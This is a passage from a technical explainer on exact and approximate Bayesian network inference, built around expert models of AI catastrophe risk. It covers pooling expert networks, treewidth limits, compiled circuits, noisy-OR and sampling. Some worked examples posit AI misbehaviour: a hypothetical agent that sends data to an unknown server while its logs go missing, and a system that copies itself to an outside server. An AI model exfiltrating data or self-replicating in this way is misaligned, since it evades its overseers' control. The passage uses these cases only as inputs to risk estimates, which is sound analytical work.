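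Modellers can choose the threshold in advance, or they can let the algorithm delete every arrow and then pick the intermediate diagram with the lowest average distance from the experts' diagrams. Unlike the genetic search, this method doesn't guarantee any particular treewidth, but it is several orders of magnitude faster.

Torrijos and colleagues tested it on 15 bnlearn networks with 8 to 441 variables. For each network they generated between 5 and 100 data sets of 5,000 cases and learned a diagram from each with a standard algorithm. They then merged these diagrams without using the data. In 61 of 90 combinations of network and number of inputs, the consensus was closer to the true diagram than the inputs were on average. It was equally close in 13 and further away in 16. It was closer to the true diagram than the full fusion was in 68 combinations, equally close in 17 and further away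 in 5.

For Win95pts, a network of 76 variables, the treewidth fell from about 20 in the input networks to about 10 in the merged network, and the distance from the true diagram fell by 58.7%. If all the variables have two states, the lower treewidth reduces the largest table from about 2 million entries to about 2,000.

These results may not carry over to a panel of experts. Each input came from an independent sample of the same true network, so an arrow that appeared in only a few of them was probably a mistake. Experts on AI risk read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, while an arrow that only one of them draws may represent a danger the others have missed. In the earlier paper, Torrijos and colleagues also tested randomly altered copies of the bnlearn networks. The consensus matched these inputs well, but for nearly every network it was further from the original than a diagram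 with no arrows, so close agreement with the inputs doesn't prove that a consensus is accurate.

Both algorithms also return only a diagram, so the modeller still has to combine the experts' probabilities. Both can drop dependencies that some expert asserted. If only one of ten experts draws an arrow and no diagram has another path between its ends, the min-cut score is 0.1, and any threshold of 0.1 or more removes the arrow.

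### Averaging the answers instead

The alternative is to keep each expert's network unchanged, run the same query on each and take a weighted average of the answers. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) calls this posterior linear pooling, as distinct from averaging the experts' tables before building a single network. The AI risk organisation SaferAI uses a related approach, sampling one expert at a time.

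The number of steps in a query is then the sum of the steps for the separate networks. In the 10-by-10 example, the formula n × dʷ⁺¹ gives 100 × 2² = 400 steps for each expert, or 800 in total, compared with 100 × 2¹¹ = 204,800 for the fused network. A separate network for a third expert with a simple diagram would add a few hundred steps, but adding that expert's arrows to the fused network could raise its treewidth and multiply the number of steps.

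A computer can process the networks one after another, so it needs only enough memory for the largest. If one expert's network is too wide for exact inference, the others are unaffected. The experts don't have to use the same variables, as long as every network contains those in the query and the evidence.

### The expert variable

If the experts share a diagram and disagree only about the numbers, a single network can give the same average. The modeller adds a variable with one state per expert, whose prior probabilities are the experts' weights, and draws an arrow from it to every other variable. When the expert variable is in state i, every table takes the values that expert i supplied. Summing it out gives

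P(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁ × P₁(x₁, …, xₙ) + … + wₘ × Pₘ(x₁, …, xₙ),

where wᵢ is the weight of expert i and Pᵢ is the joint distribution in that expert's network. This is the linear pool of the m experts' joint distributions, so any prior probability computed from it is the weighted average of their separate answers.

The expert variable is a common cause without parents, so it raises the treewidth by at most 1. The treewidth of Pilditch's network would rise from 5 to 6. With ten experts, the groups would have 2,000 entries in total instead of 200, which is as many as ten separate junction trees would have.

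This equivalence does not hold when the experts draw different diagrams. A single network must then include the arrows from every diagram, so its treewidth can be as high as that of the full fusion plus 1. The modeller can avoid this by fixing the expert variable to each of its states in turn and dropping the arrows absent from that expert's diagram, which amounts to querying the networks separately.

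Averaging the experts' tables row by row gives a different answer from averaging their joint distributions. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two experts and two events, A and B:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expert 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

One expert puts the probability that A and B both occur at 0.08 and the other puts it at 0.64, for an average of 0.36. Averaging their probability tables row by row first gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If both experts reverse the arrow between A and B without changing their beliefs, averaging the new tables gives 0.333. Row-by-row averaging keeps the shared diagram and its treewidth, but the result depends on which way the experts drew the arrow.

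### Independences that averaging loses

Averaging joint distributions can instead make events dependent even when every expert regards them as independent. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, both experts regard two events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, whose product is 0.3575. But the average probability that both happen is (0.25 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.365, so the events are not independent in the averaged distribution.

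The difference arises because the expert variable is a common cause of both events. Observing the first event makes the second expert more credible, and that expert also thinks the second event more likely. This dependence reflects uncertainty about whom to believe, and neither expert thinks that one event affects the other. Without the expert variable, the diagram generally needs an edge between every pair of variables to represent the average exactly. Pennock and Wellman therefore recommend keeping the experts' networks separate when computing a linear pool.

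The average of the experts' networks does not correspond to any single causal diagram of the risk factors. If one expert believes that incentives cause misalignment and another believes the reverse, the average gives a probability of catastrophe but does not show which expert is right. The modeller can still use each expert's network to predict the effect of a policy, then average the predictions.

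Other ways of combining beliefs don't fully solve the problem. Pennock and Wellman proved that no method can always preserve the independences between pairs of events that all the experts accept if it also meets three conditions. The conditions are that the method returns the experts' distribution when they all share one, doesn't simply copy one expert, and makes the relative probability of two complete scenarios depend only on the probabilities the experts gave those two.

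The logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, preserves some of the conditional independences that the experts share. If no expert's moral graph has an edge between two variables, the combined network doesn't need one either. Networks with the same diagram can therefore be combined without raising the treewidth. If the diagrams differ, the combined network needs the union of their moral graphs, which in the 10-by-10 example has a treewidth of 10.

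The logarithmic pool also gives a lot of influence to experts who think an event is very unlikely. Suppose catastrophe is the only variable, and two equally weighted experts put its probability at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool gives about 5%, and the logarithmic pool about 1%. If one expert says zero, the logarithmic pool gives zero whatever the other says.

### How evidence changes the experts' weights

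When evidence arrives, the modeller has to decide whether to keep the experts' original weights. Under the linear pool, a conditional probability is the average probability of the query and the evidence together, divided by the average probability of the evidence. This is the same as averaging the experts' conditional answers with new weights:

new weight of expert i = wᵢ × Pᵢ(evidence) / (w₁ × P₁(evidence) + … + wₘ × Pₘ(evidence)).

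Experts who considered the evidence more likely receive more weight. With an expert variable in the network, message passing makes this adjustment automatically, but a modeller who queries separate networks must also compute the probability of the evidence in each one.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose one expert holds Pilditch's views, with a 32.2% chance that someone builds an AGI by 2070 and a 4.9% chance of catastrophe if so. A second expert gives a 4% chance that someone builds one and a 40% chance of catastrophe if so. Both put the overall probability of catastrophe at about 1.6%. If someone then builds an AGI, averaging their conditional probabilities with equal weights gives 22.5%. Using the new weights, 89% for the first expert and 11% for the second, gives 8.8%.

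Keeping equal weights contradicts the pool's earlier probabilities. Before the build, the pooled probability of an AGI was 18.1%. Multiplying that by the equal-weight figure of 22.5% implies a 4.1% chance of catastrophe, although both experts had put it at 1.6%. With the new weights, the product is still 1.6%.

The objection to reweighting is that a poor forecast of whether AGI will be built may be weak evidence about someone's judgement of its dangers. A modeller who accepts this can use one expert variable for the tables about feasibility and construction and another for the tables about danger. Each variable raises the treewidth by at most 1. The evidence then mainly changes the weights for the first group of tables, but the network also gives weight to combinations of views that no expert holds. Giving every table its own independent expert variable is the same as averaging the tables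 row by row.

The weights hardly change if the experts found the evidence about equally likely. In an example from Matzkevich and Abramson's 1992 paper, two experts put the probability of the evidence at 0.62 and 0.63, and their conditional answers were 0.97 and 0.14. The average of those answers is 0.56 with equal weights and 0.55 with the updated weights. Averaging the tables first gives 0.66, so the choice of what to average matters more here than the reweighting.

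An intervention, such as a government forcing a variable into a state, does not change the experts' weights, because it is not evidence about which expert is right. In the network with an expert variable, the intervention deletes every arrow into the forced variable, including the one from the expert variable.

Interpreting the weights as probabilities also assumes that exactly one expert's whole network is correct. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) drops this assumption by giving each expert a separate probability of being right. If three experts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that only the second and third are right is (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. The method merges the models within each group of experts whose models are compatible, and weights each merged model by the chance that exactly those experts are right. The number of merged models can grow exponentially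 with the number of experts. Ten experts whose models are all compatible form 1,023 groups, each with a merged model to query.

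## When treewidth is a hard limit and when it is not

Merging experts' diagrams, adding years or adding incident reports can raise a network's treewidth so far that no computer can hold the junction tree's tables. Another exact method may still work, depending on the network's probabilities. The theorems that make treewidth a hard limit apply to methods that must work for every possible set of probability tables. Experts' tables often contain zeros or follow simple rules, and some algorithms take advantage of this.

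### Why exact inference is hard in general

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. For example, a network for "(a or b) and (not a or c)" can give a, b and c a probability of 0.5 each of being true. It has one variable for each bracket, true exactly when the bracket is true, and a final variable that is true when both brackets are. Four of the eight combinations of a, b and c make the formula true, so the final variable has a probability of 4/8 of being true.

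This probability is above zero only if some combination satisfies the formula. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when brackets can have three terms. A fast exact method for all Bayesian networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

With n starting variables, multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that inference is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are easy to check. If every bracket has two terms, a computer can find a solution quickly, but counting all the solutions is still #P-complete.

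Neither result identifies which networks are hard. The junction tree algorithm handles large networks easily if their treewidth is small, so the next question is whether any other property of the graph would make inference just as easy.

### Why no other property of the graph will do

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2008) asked whether inference stays fast on any family of graphs with growing treewidth. For each treewidth k, they took the easiest graph and then the hardest tables for that graph. They proved that the running time still grows faster than any polynomial in k, even when every variable has only two states.

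The theorem covers every family of graphs, but for each graph it shows only that some tables make inference hard. A modeller's particular tables may be easier.

The proof reduces inference on planar graphs, which is already NP-hard, to inference on graphs of large treewidth. Deleting variables, deleting edges and contracting edges can turn any graph of large enough treewidth into a grid, and a large enough grid into any planar graph. The right tables can reproduce each of these operations. A table filled with ones has the same effect as deleting an edge, and a table with a one where two variables agree and a zero where they differ has the same effect as merging them. A fast method for the graph of large treewidth would therefore also solve the planar problem.

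These graphs have a table on every edge and no arrows. A Bayesian network can reproduce such a table with an observed common effect of two variables, such as an incident report with two possible causes. If nobody has observed the reports, inference in the same network may be easy, because the algorithm can prune the reports.

The proof needed two assumptions. The first, which remains unproved, is a stronger form of P ≠ NP that also rules out fast methods that use a different program for each input size. The second was that the treewidth needed to guarantee a g-by-g grid grows only polynomially with g. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved the second in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, so the proof now needs only the first.

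The best bound is still far too loose to show that exact inference is infeasible in a particular network. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) reduced the treewidth needed to guarantee a g-by-g grid minor to about g⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms. By that formula, guaranteeing even a 10-by-10 grid requires a treewidth of about a billion.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) worked with Bayesian networks directly in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. They began with constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing a value for each variable so that every restriction on a pair of variables holds. Their network gives each of these variables a uniform prior, and adds a true-or-false variable for each restriction and AND gates that check whether all the restrictions hold.

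Kwisthout and colleagues placed small gates along a tree decomposition, each passing its result to the next, because a single gate with every restriction as a parent would create a very large clique. The gates raise the treewidth by at most three. The last gate has a positive probability of being true exactly when the original problem has a solution, so inference is at least as hard as constraint satisfaction at almost the same treewidth.

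They combined this construction with a 2007 theorem by Dániel Marx to show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can reduce the exponent in the running time much below w / log w, where w is the treewidth. The junction tree would then be close to optimal. This bound is weaker than the 2008 theorem in one respect, because it doesn't rule out that inference is easy on some special families of graphs.

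The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 removed the premise of both this bound and a sharper version of the theorem by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Their main theorem and the construction with AND gates do not depend on the hypothesis. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within a month. OpenAI's algorithm in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* also counts solutions, so in principle it can compute exact probabilities in networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, but Szeider's finding about the algorithm means that modellers gain nothing from it in practice.

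### Limits that need no unproved assumption

Some limits hold whether or not P equals NP. They apply to methods that treat the table entries as unknowns and combine them by arithmetic, as the junction tree algorithm does.

Suppose a graph has treewidth w, every variable has d states and every edge has a table. The total to compute is the sum, over all combinations of states, of the product of one table entry per edge. *Graph Homomorphism Polynomials* (2020) proves that any method limited to addition and multiplication needs on the order of dʷ⁺¹ operations for these sums, even if all the edges share one table. The junction tree algorithm uses the same number, up to a factor that depends on the graph. *Monotone Bounded-Depth Complexity of Homomorphism Polynomials* (2025) extends the result to calculations with few successive rounds of multiplication. Such calculations can need even more operations,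 because they correspond to tree decompositions of limited depth.

Subtraction can break this barrier because it lets terms cancel, but it does not make every network easy. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof about the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row and column gives a product of the entries picked, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that computing the permanent by addition, subtraction and multiplication takes more steps than any polynomial in n.

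A Bayesian network with small tables can encode the permanent of a matrix, using one two-state variable for each entry and gates that check each row and column. Therefore, no general formula built from addition, subtraction and multiplication can compute exact probabilities for all networks in a polynomial number of steps. The proven lower bound is only slightly above polynomial, far below the junction tree algorithm's exponential running time. It also leaves P versus NP open, because programs can use other operations.

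To do better than the junction tree on a network of large treewidth, an algorithm therefore has to use something about the tables themselves.

### Skipping impossible combinations

The junction tree reserves space even for impossible combinations, such as those in the 43 zero rows of Pilditch's tables. An arithmetic circuit, a stored calculation made of additions and multiplications, can leave out these combinations.

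The inputs to such a circuit are the probabilities from the tables and an indicator, written λ, for every state of every variable (Darwiche, 2022, *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*). To enter evidence, one sets the indicators of the states the evidence rules out to 0 and leaves the others at 1.

Take three of Pilditch's variables: a viable design (De), a susceptible system (SSu) and sufficient power (Po), which requires both. They have eight joint states, but four are impossible. With ¬ for "not", the circuit for the other four is

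0.65 × λ(De) × [0.2 × λ(SSu) × λ(Po) + 0.8 × λ(¬SSu) × λ(¬Po)]
+ 0.35 × λ(¬De) × λ(¬Po) × [0.2 × λ(SSu) + 0.8 × λ(¬SSu)].

Setting λ(Po) to 0 gives the probability that the AI lacks power, 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 = 0.87. Setting λ(¬De) to 0 as well gives 0.52. The probability of a viable design given insufficient power is therefore 0.52 / 0.87, or about 60%. Evaluating the circuit takes a number of steps proportional to its size. A second pass in the opposite direction gives the probabilities for all the variables at once.

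The compiled circuit can also handle interventions, which force a variable into a state by setting the probabilities in its own table to 1 and its indicators to match that state. But if the compiler has dropped the variable's zero terms, they can't be changed. Forcing Po to be true without a susceptible system would need a new circuit.

For larger networks, software can build the circuit through weighted model counting. It translates the tables into logical rules, attaches the probabilities as weights and adds up the weights of all the combinations that satisfy the rules. Pilditch's 43 zero rows reduce to ten rules:

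- misaligned goals, escape from control and power each require a viable design;
- power also requires a susceptible system;
- a build requires feasibility and a viable design;
- a catastrophe requires misaligned goals, escape from control, power and a build.

The row with a probability of 1 adds the rule that a viable design in a susceptible system always has enough power. Only 232 of the network's 2,048 joint states satisfy all the rules.

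The saving is greater for the probability of catastrophe. Setting AIX to true forces MAG, CCo, Po and Bu to be true, and these in turn force De, SSu and BFe. Only SBl, Op and In can still vary, so only 8 of the 1,024 terms in the original sum are above zero. SBl also no longer interacts with the other two, which leaves two short sums to multiply:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6²) × (0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.01576.

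The figures 0.405 and 0.595 are the averages over Op from the inward pass. The remaining calculation has width 1 instead of 5.

The same reasoning works on a larger scale. If a catastrophe required 40 separate conditions, the outcome and its parents would form a group of 41 variables, and its table would take up 18 TB. The solver can compute the probability of the catastrophe without building that table, because the catastrophe happens only if all 40 conditions hold, which fixes their values.

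According to Darwiche, compiled circuits have made exact inference practical on some networks with treewidths in the hundreds. At a width of 100, a single junction tree table for two-state variables would have more than 10³⁰ entries. Darwiche also cites a 2021 comparison by Agrawal, Pote and Meel of at least a dozen inference algorithms, in which circuit-based methods were among the most efficient.

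Such results depend on where the zeros are. The hard networks in the two theorems above also consist largely of zeros and ones, so a high proportion of zeros does not guarantee easy inference. The zeros in Pilditch's network help with the catastrophe query because the rules form chains of necessary conditions, and one observation at the end of a chain determines everything before it.

The zeros also have to be exact. If an expert is unwilling to rule out a catastrophe in the 30 zero rows of AIX's table and enters 0.001 in each, the total probability rises only from 1.58% to 1.67%, but observing a catastrophe no longer fixes the value of any of its parents. A modeller can recover most of the saved computation by keeping the original zeros and adding a separate variable, "some other route to catastrophe", with a probability of 0.001. AIX then happens if either the original conditions or the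 other route produces it.

Repeated rows offer a smaller saving. The incentive variable has no zeros in its 16 rows, but when the AI is opaque, the incentive is 0.8 whatever the dangers are. This context-specific independence reduces the 16 rows to eight distinct cases, and a circuit can store the 0.8 once instead of eight times.

### Noisy-OR tables

A noisy-OR is a table built from one number per cause, on the assumption that each cause can produce the effect independently. If cause i is present, it produces the effect with probability qᵢ. A further number, the leak q₀, covers causes outside the model. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and the leak does too:

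P(effect) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (product of 1 − qᵢ over the causes present).

A variable with p two-state parents then needs p + 1 numbers instead of 2ᵖ, or 11 instead of 1,024 for ten parents. Experts also have easier questions to answer, because they consider only one cause at a time. If two causes have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 and there is no leak, the probability with both present can be calculated as 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so experts don't have to estimate it.

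The noisy-OR form helps with computation as well as elicitation. The probability that the effect is absent is a product with one factor per cause, so observing its absence creates no links between the causes, even though they are all parents of the same variable. Only observing that the effect is present links them, and the probability of its presence is one minus the same product.

### Quickscore and many incident reports

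David Heckerman's 1989 Quickscore algorithm uses this for medical diagnosis, in networks where diseases are independent causes of findings. In an AI incident, the causes might be faults or threats and the findings might be reports. Suppose a company's AI agent has sent data to an unknown server, and its logs are missing. Each cause has a prior probability and a strength for each report, and the model has no leak term, so a report can occur only if one of these causes produces it.

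| Cause | Prior | Strength for the data transfer | Strength for the missing logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Misuse by a user | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Software fault | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The probability of both events is 1, minus the probability of no transfer, minus the probability of no missing logs, plus the probability of neither. Each of these is a product over the causes:

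| Events assumed absent | Sign | Product over the three causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | + | 1 |
| Data transfer | − | 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.8193 |
| Missing logs | − | 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8483 |
| Both | + | 0.93 × 0.844 × 0.926 = 0.7268 |

The 0.93 in the last row, for example, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, the probability that the goals are not misaligned plus the probability that they are misaligned but produce neither event. The total is 0.0593. Repeating the calculation with misaligned goals fixed as true gives 0.0273, so the two reports raise the probability of misaligned goals from 10% to 46%.

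With m positive reports, there are 2ᵐ products, each with one factor per cause. The running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of positive reports but only linearly with the number of causes. Negative reports, such as a check that found no tampering, change the factors but add no products.

In QMR-DT, the medical network that is too wide for the junction tree, a typical difficult case has 36 positive findings. Quickscore would need 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, products for such a case, each with some 600 factors, one per disease. At a billion multiplications per second, this would take about 11 hours. Each additional positive finding doubles the time, so 46 findings would take more than a year.

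Rounding errors are a further problem because the products have alternating signs and nearly cancel. If 36 findings together have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the rounding error in the usual 16-digit arithmetic is far larger than the answer, so the program has to carry many more digits.

The original Quickscore assumes that the causes are independent, which is implausible for AI risks that all depend on general capability. The method extends to dependent causes because each of the 2ᵐ products has a separate factor for each cause and so adds no links between them. The modeller can run the junction tree algorithm on the network of causes once for each product. This takes 2ᵐ times as much computation as inference on the network without the reports, but it does not raise the treewidth.

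In Pilditch's network, observing a report that could be caused by any variable except AIX required a table of 1,024 entries. If the report has a noisy-OR table, two passes over the original 200 entries are enough. Each additional positive report doubles the number of passes. With three or more such reports, the ordinary junction tree is better for a network this small, because its largest group has ten variables however many reports arrive. Noisy-OR is most useful in networks with many causes and few positive reports. For example, a network with a hundred loosely connected causes and ten vague reports would take 1,024 passes over small tables.

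If each report has only a few causes, it may be better to split the noisy-OR into a chain of two-input OR gates. This is parent divorcing, but for a noisy-OR it reproduces the table exactly. The amount of computation then depends on the treewidth of the network with the gates included instead of on the number of positive reports.

### Deterministic mechanisms and causal treewidth

Skipping zero terms requires knowing where the zeros are. Darwiche describes a newer method that requires knowing only which variables are completely determined by their parents. The table for such a variable contains only zeros and ones, and each row allows exactly one state. Darwiche calls this table a mechanism, and the method works even if nobody knows which state each row allows.

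Suppose three tables contain X. The first is a mechanism that gives X as a function of Y, the second links X to Z and the third links X to W. Summing out X normally means multiplying all three, which creates a table over X, Y, Z and W. But for any value of Y, only one value of X is possible, so the sum has only one term that is not zero. The algorithm can therefore use the mechanism twice, once with each of the other tables:

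(sum over X of mechanism × second table) × (sum over X of mechanism × third table).

Neither calculation involves more than three variables. Applying this throughout a junction tree removes variables from some of its groups, a process called thinning. The causal treewidth is the smallest width of any thinned junction tree, and never exceeds the ordinary treewidth.

Causal treewidth can be much smaller than treewidth. In an example from Darwiche, two hidden causes each determine a separate set of n variables, and every pair with one variable from each set has a common effect. The treewidth is n + 1, but the causal treewidth is 2 for any n. With n = 30, the network has 962 variables, and the largest table shrinks from 4.3 billion entries to 8.

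The method in this example works only if each hidden cause completely determines its effects. In the common-cause model of AI capabilities described earlier, general capability only raises the probability of each specific capability, so the method does not apply. A modeller could turn any probability table into a deterministic mechanism by adding a hidden random input, but this does not by itself reduce the computation. In the example with X, the hidden input would enter both halves of the calculation, and summing it out would again produce a table over four variables.

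Mechanisms also matter for counterfactual queries, such as whether an incident would have happened if a safeguard had been in place. One way to answer these is with a twin network, which contains two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for the alternative, with shared hidden causes. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original network has causal treewidth w, the twin's is at most 2w + 1. If the model's causal treewidth is 5, the twin's is at most 11, which is easy to handle. If the model's is 20, the bound is 41, and the largest table could exceed the memory of almost any single computer.

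Counterfactuals also require more from experts. Ordinary probability tables do not determine how the same case would have turned out under different conditions, so the experts would have to describe the mechanisms and hidden causes too.

### Testing the elicited tables

Pilditch's six variables with parents can be tested against all three conditions. For the last column, the noisy-OR has to be reversed, with "no catastrophe" as the effect and missing preconditions as the causes. A catastrophe needs all its preconditions, so no single parent can cause one, but the absence of any one precondition can prevent it.

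| Variable | Rows with probability zero | Mechanism? | Exact reversed noisy-OR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAG (misaligned goals) | 2 of 4 | no | yes |
| CCo (escapes control) | 2 of 4 | no | yes |
| Po (sufficient power) | 3 of 4 | yes | yes |
| In (incentive) | 0 of 16 | no | no |
| Bu (AGI built) | 6 of 8 | no | yes |
| AIX (catastrophe) | 30 of 32 | no | yes |

For AIX, a missing build, missing power, aligned goals or effective control each prevents a catastrophe with probability 1. A missing incentive prevents one with probability 0.895, and the leak is 0.05. With no incentive and everything else in place, the probability of catastrophe is 0.95 × (1 − 0.895) ≈ 0.10, as in Pilditch's table. These six numbers reproduce all 32 of its rows, but they don't reduce the expert's work, because only two of them require judgement, the same number as before.

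Causal treewidth does not help with this network. Only Po's table is deterministic, and it is not deterministic in every run, because Pilditch's simulation applies a margin of error even to its probability of 1. AIX's table has six variables and is not deterministic, so some group must still contain all six, and the causal treewidth is 5.

A noisy-OR assumes that causes act independently, so it cannot represent how dangers combine in the incentive variable. When users can see the dangers, Pilditch sets the probability of an incentive at 0.8 if there are none and 0.7 if there is exactly one of misaligned goals, escape from control and power. A noisy-OR for "no incentive" that fits these values multiplies the probability of an incentive by 0.875 for each visible danger. It gives 0.61 for an AI that is misaligned and uncontrollable but lacks power. Pilditch gives 0.01, reasoning that people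 might accept either fault alone but not both together.

Suppose a modeller uses the noisy-OR for these rows anyway and leaves the incentive at 0.8 for an opaque AI. The error carries through to the results:

| Result | Pilditch's table | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive when all three dangers are visible | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1.58% | 2.47% |
| Probability of catastrophe if the AI is transparent | 0.23% | 2.02% |
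| Reduction in risk from making AI transparent | 85% | 18% |

With the noisy-OR, the overall probability rises by more than half, and transparency removes less than a fifth of the risk instead of most of it. Neither version is based on data, but the expert rejected the assumption behind the noisy-OR and had stated the view it replaces.

Noisy-OR is easier to justify for incident reports than for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. A misaligned model, a malicious user and a software fault can each produce a suspicious log entry on its own. Noisy-AND is a better fit for a cyberattack that needs a capable model, a well-resourced attacker and a vulnerable target, provided that each missing condition reduces the chance of success by a fixed proportion, regardless of which others are missing.

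Experts can check that assumption by estimating some combinations directly and comparing their estimates with the formula's results. With ten parents, the noisy-OR takes 11 questions and checking every pair takes another 45, for a total of 56 instead of the 1,024 needed to fill in the full table. Checking pairs would have exposed the problem with the incentive table, where the disagreement appears when just two dangers occur together, but it can miss interactions that need three or more causes.

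## Approximate inference and rare catastrophes

If a network's treewidth is too large for the junction tree algorithm and its tables have no structure that makes exact inference feasible, modellers have to accept an approximate answer. They can simulate the network many times and count how often a catastrophe happens, or pass messages around the original diagram without first grouping its variables into a tree. Neither approach needs tables that grow exponentially with treewidth. But sampling becomes slow when the event or the evidence is rare, and message passing can converge to a wrong answer with no sign of error.

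### Forward sampling

Forward sampling draws one complete scenario at a time, starting with the variables that have no parents. In Pilditch's network, the program makes BFe (a feasible build) and De (a viable design) each true with probability 0.65, and likewise draws the other variables without parents from their own probabilities. It then draws each remaining variable from the row of its table that matches the states already drawn for its parents. The share of scenarios that end in catastrophe is the estimate of P(AIX).

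Each scenario takes one draw per variable, so the computation required does not depend on treewidth. Pilditch's simulation of 10,000 runs used random sampling to vary the probabilities in the tables instead of the states of the variables.

The number of samples needed depends on how rare the event is. Let p be its true probability and N the number of samples. Each sample counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N independent samples has a standard error, or typical error, of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error r, and solving for N gives

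N = (1 − p) / (p × r²).

For a relative error of 10%, the sample has to contain about 100 catastrophes. The times below assume a network of 1,000 variables and a computer that makes a billion draws per second.

| Probability of the event | Samples for 10% error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58% | 6,200 | 0.006 seconds |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| One in a million | 100 million | 100 seconds |
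| One in a billion | 100 billion | 28 hours |

An ordinary computer can estimate the probability of even a one-in-a-million catastrophe by sampling, if there is no evidence to condition on. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

An estimate falls within one standard error of the truth only about two times in three. An estimate from Pilditch's network needs about 24,000 samples to fall within 10% of the truth 95% of the time, if the errors are normally distributed. A bound in *Confidence Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Cheng and Druzdzel, 2013), which does not require that assumption, gives about 48,000.

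These formulas require p, the number the modeller is trying to find. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (Pradhan and Dagum, 2013) describes a stopping rule that does not need p. The program samples until it has drawn a fixed number of catastrophes, about 1,170 for the same accuracy and confidence. In Pilditch's network this would take about 74,000 samples.

Comparing policies can take far more samples than estimating a single probability. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1.58% to 1.50%. With 6,200 independent samples each with and without the safeguard, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.16 percentage points, twice the 0.08-point difference between the true probabilities. Reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.04 points would take about 190,000 samples for each case.

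### Why evidence makes sampling harder

The simplest way to include evidence is rejection sampling, which discards every scenario that contradicts it. If the evidence has probability e, the program keeps only a fraction e of its samples. To estimate the probability q of a catastrophe given the evidence, it has to draw about

(1 − q) / (q × r² × e)

samples in total. For Pilditch's network, the probability of catastrophe given that someone has built an AGI is 4.90%. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 1,900 accepted samples. Since 32.2% of scenarios include a build, the program has to draw about 6,000, slightly fewer than for the prior probability.

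Rare evidence requires many more samples. Suppose a network includes three incident reports whose joint probability is one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe given all three is 20%. The program needs only 400 accepted samples, but it has to draw 400 million to get them. The prior probability of catastrophe in the same network might still be 1.58%, which would take only 6,200 samples to estimate. Estimating the conditional probability given ten unlikely reports could take more samples than any computer could draw.

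Interventions do not have this problem. To force a build, the program sets Bu to true instead of sampling it from its table, and samples every other variable as before, so it rejects no samples. Estimating the resulting 2.73% probability of catastrophe takes about 3,600 samples.

### Likelihood weighting

Likelihood weighting avoids rejecting samples by fixing the observed variables at their known states and sampling only the others. It weights each sample by the probability of the evidence given the states of the observed variables' parents in that sample. The estimate of P(catastrophe given evidence) is the total weight of the samples with a catastrophe divided by the total weight of all samples.

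Zeros in the tables can still waste most of the samples. If the evidence is that someone has built an AGI, the 58% of samples that lack a feasible build, a viable design or both have zero weight. If the evidence is a catastrophe, 97% of samples have zero weight because at least one of MAG, CCo, Po and Bu is false.

Likelihood weighting also works poorly when the evidence points to a cause that was very unlikely beforehand. Suppose the probability that an AI system has copied itself to an outside server is 0.0001. An alert sounds with probability 0.8 if it has and 0.00002 if it has not. The overall probability of an alert is then about 0.0001, and an alert raises the probability that the system has copied itself to 0.8.

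The program fixes the alert as true but still samples the copy from its prior. With 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that none contains a copy. If none does, all the samples have the same tiny weight, and the program estimates the probability of a copy as zero.

Importance sampling corrects this by drawing the rare state more often than it occurs under the prior. It multiplies each sample's weight by the state's true probability divided by its sampling probability, so the estimate of the alert's probability remains correct on average. The last column shows how many samples each method needs to estimate the alert's probability to within 10%.

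| Method | Chance of sampling a copy | Weight with a copy | Weight without a copy | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting alerts | 0.0001 | not used | not used | 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood weighting | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.00002 | 640,000 |
| Importance sampling | 0.5 | 0.00016 | 0.00004 | 36 |
| Importance sampling | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

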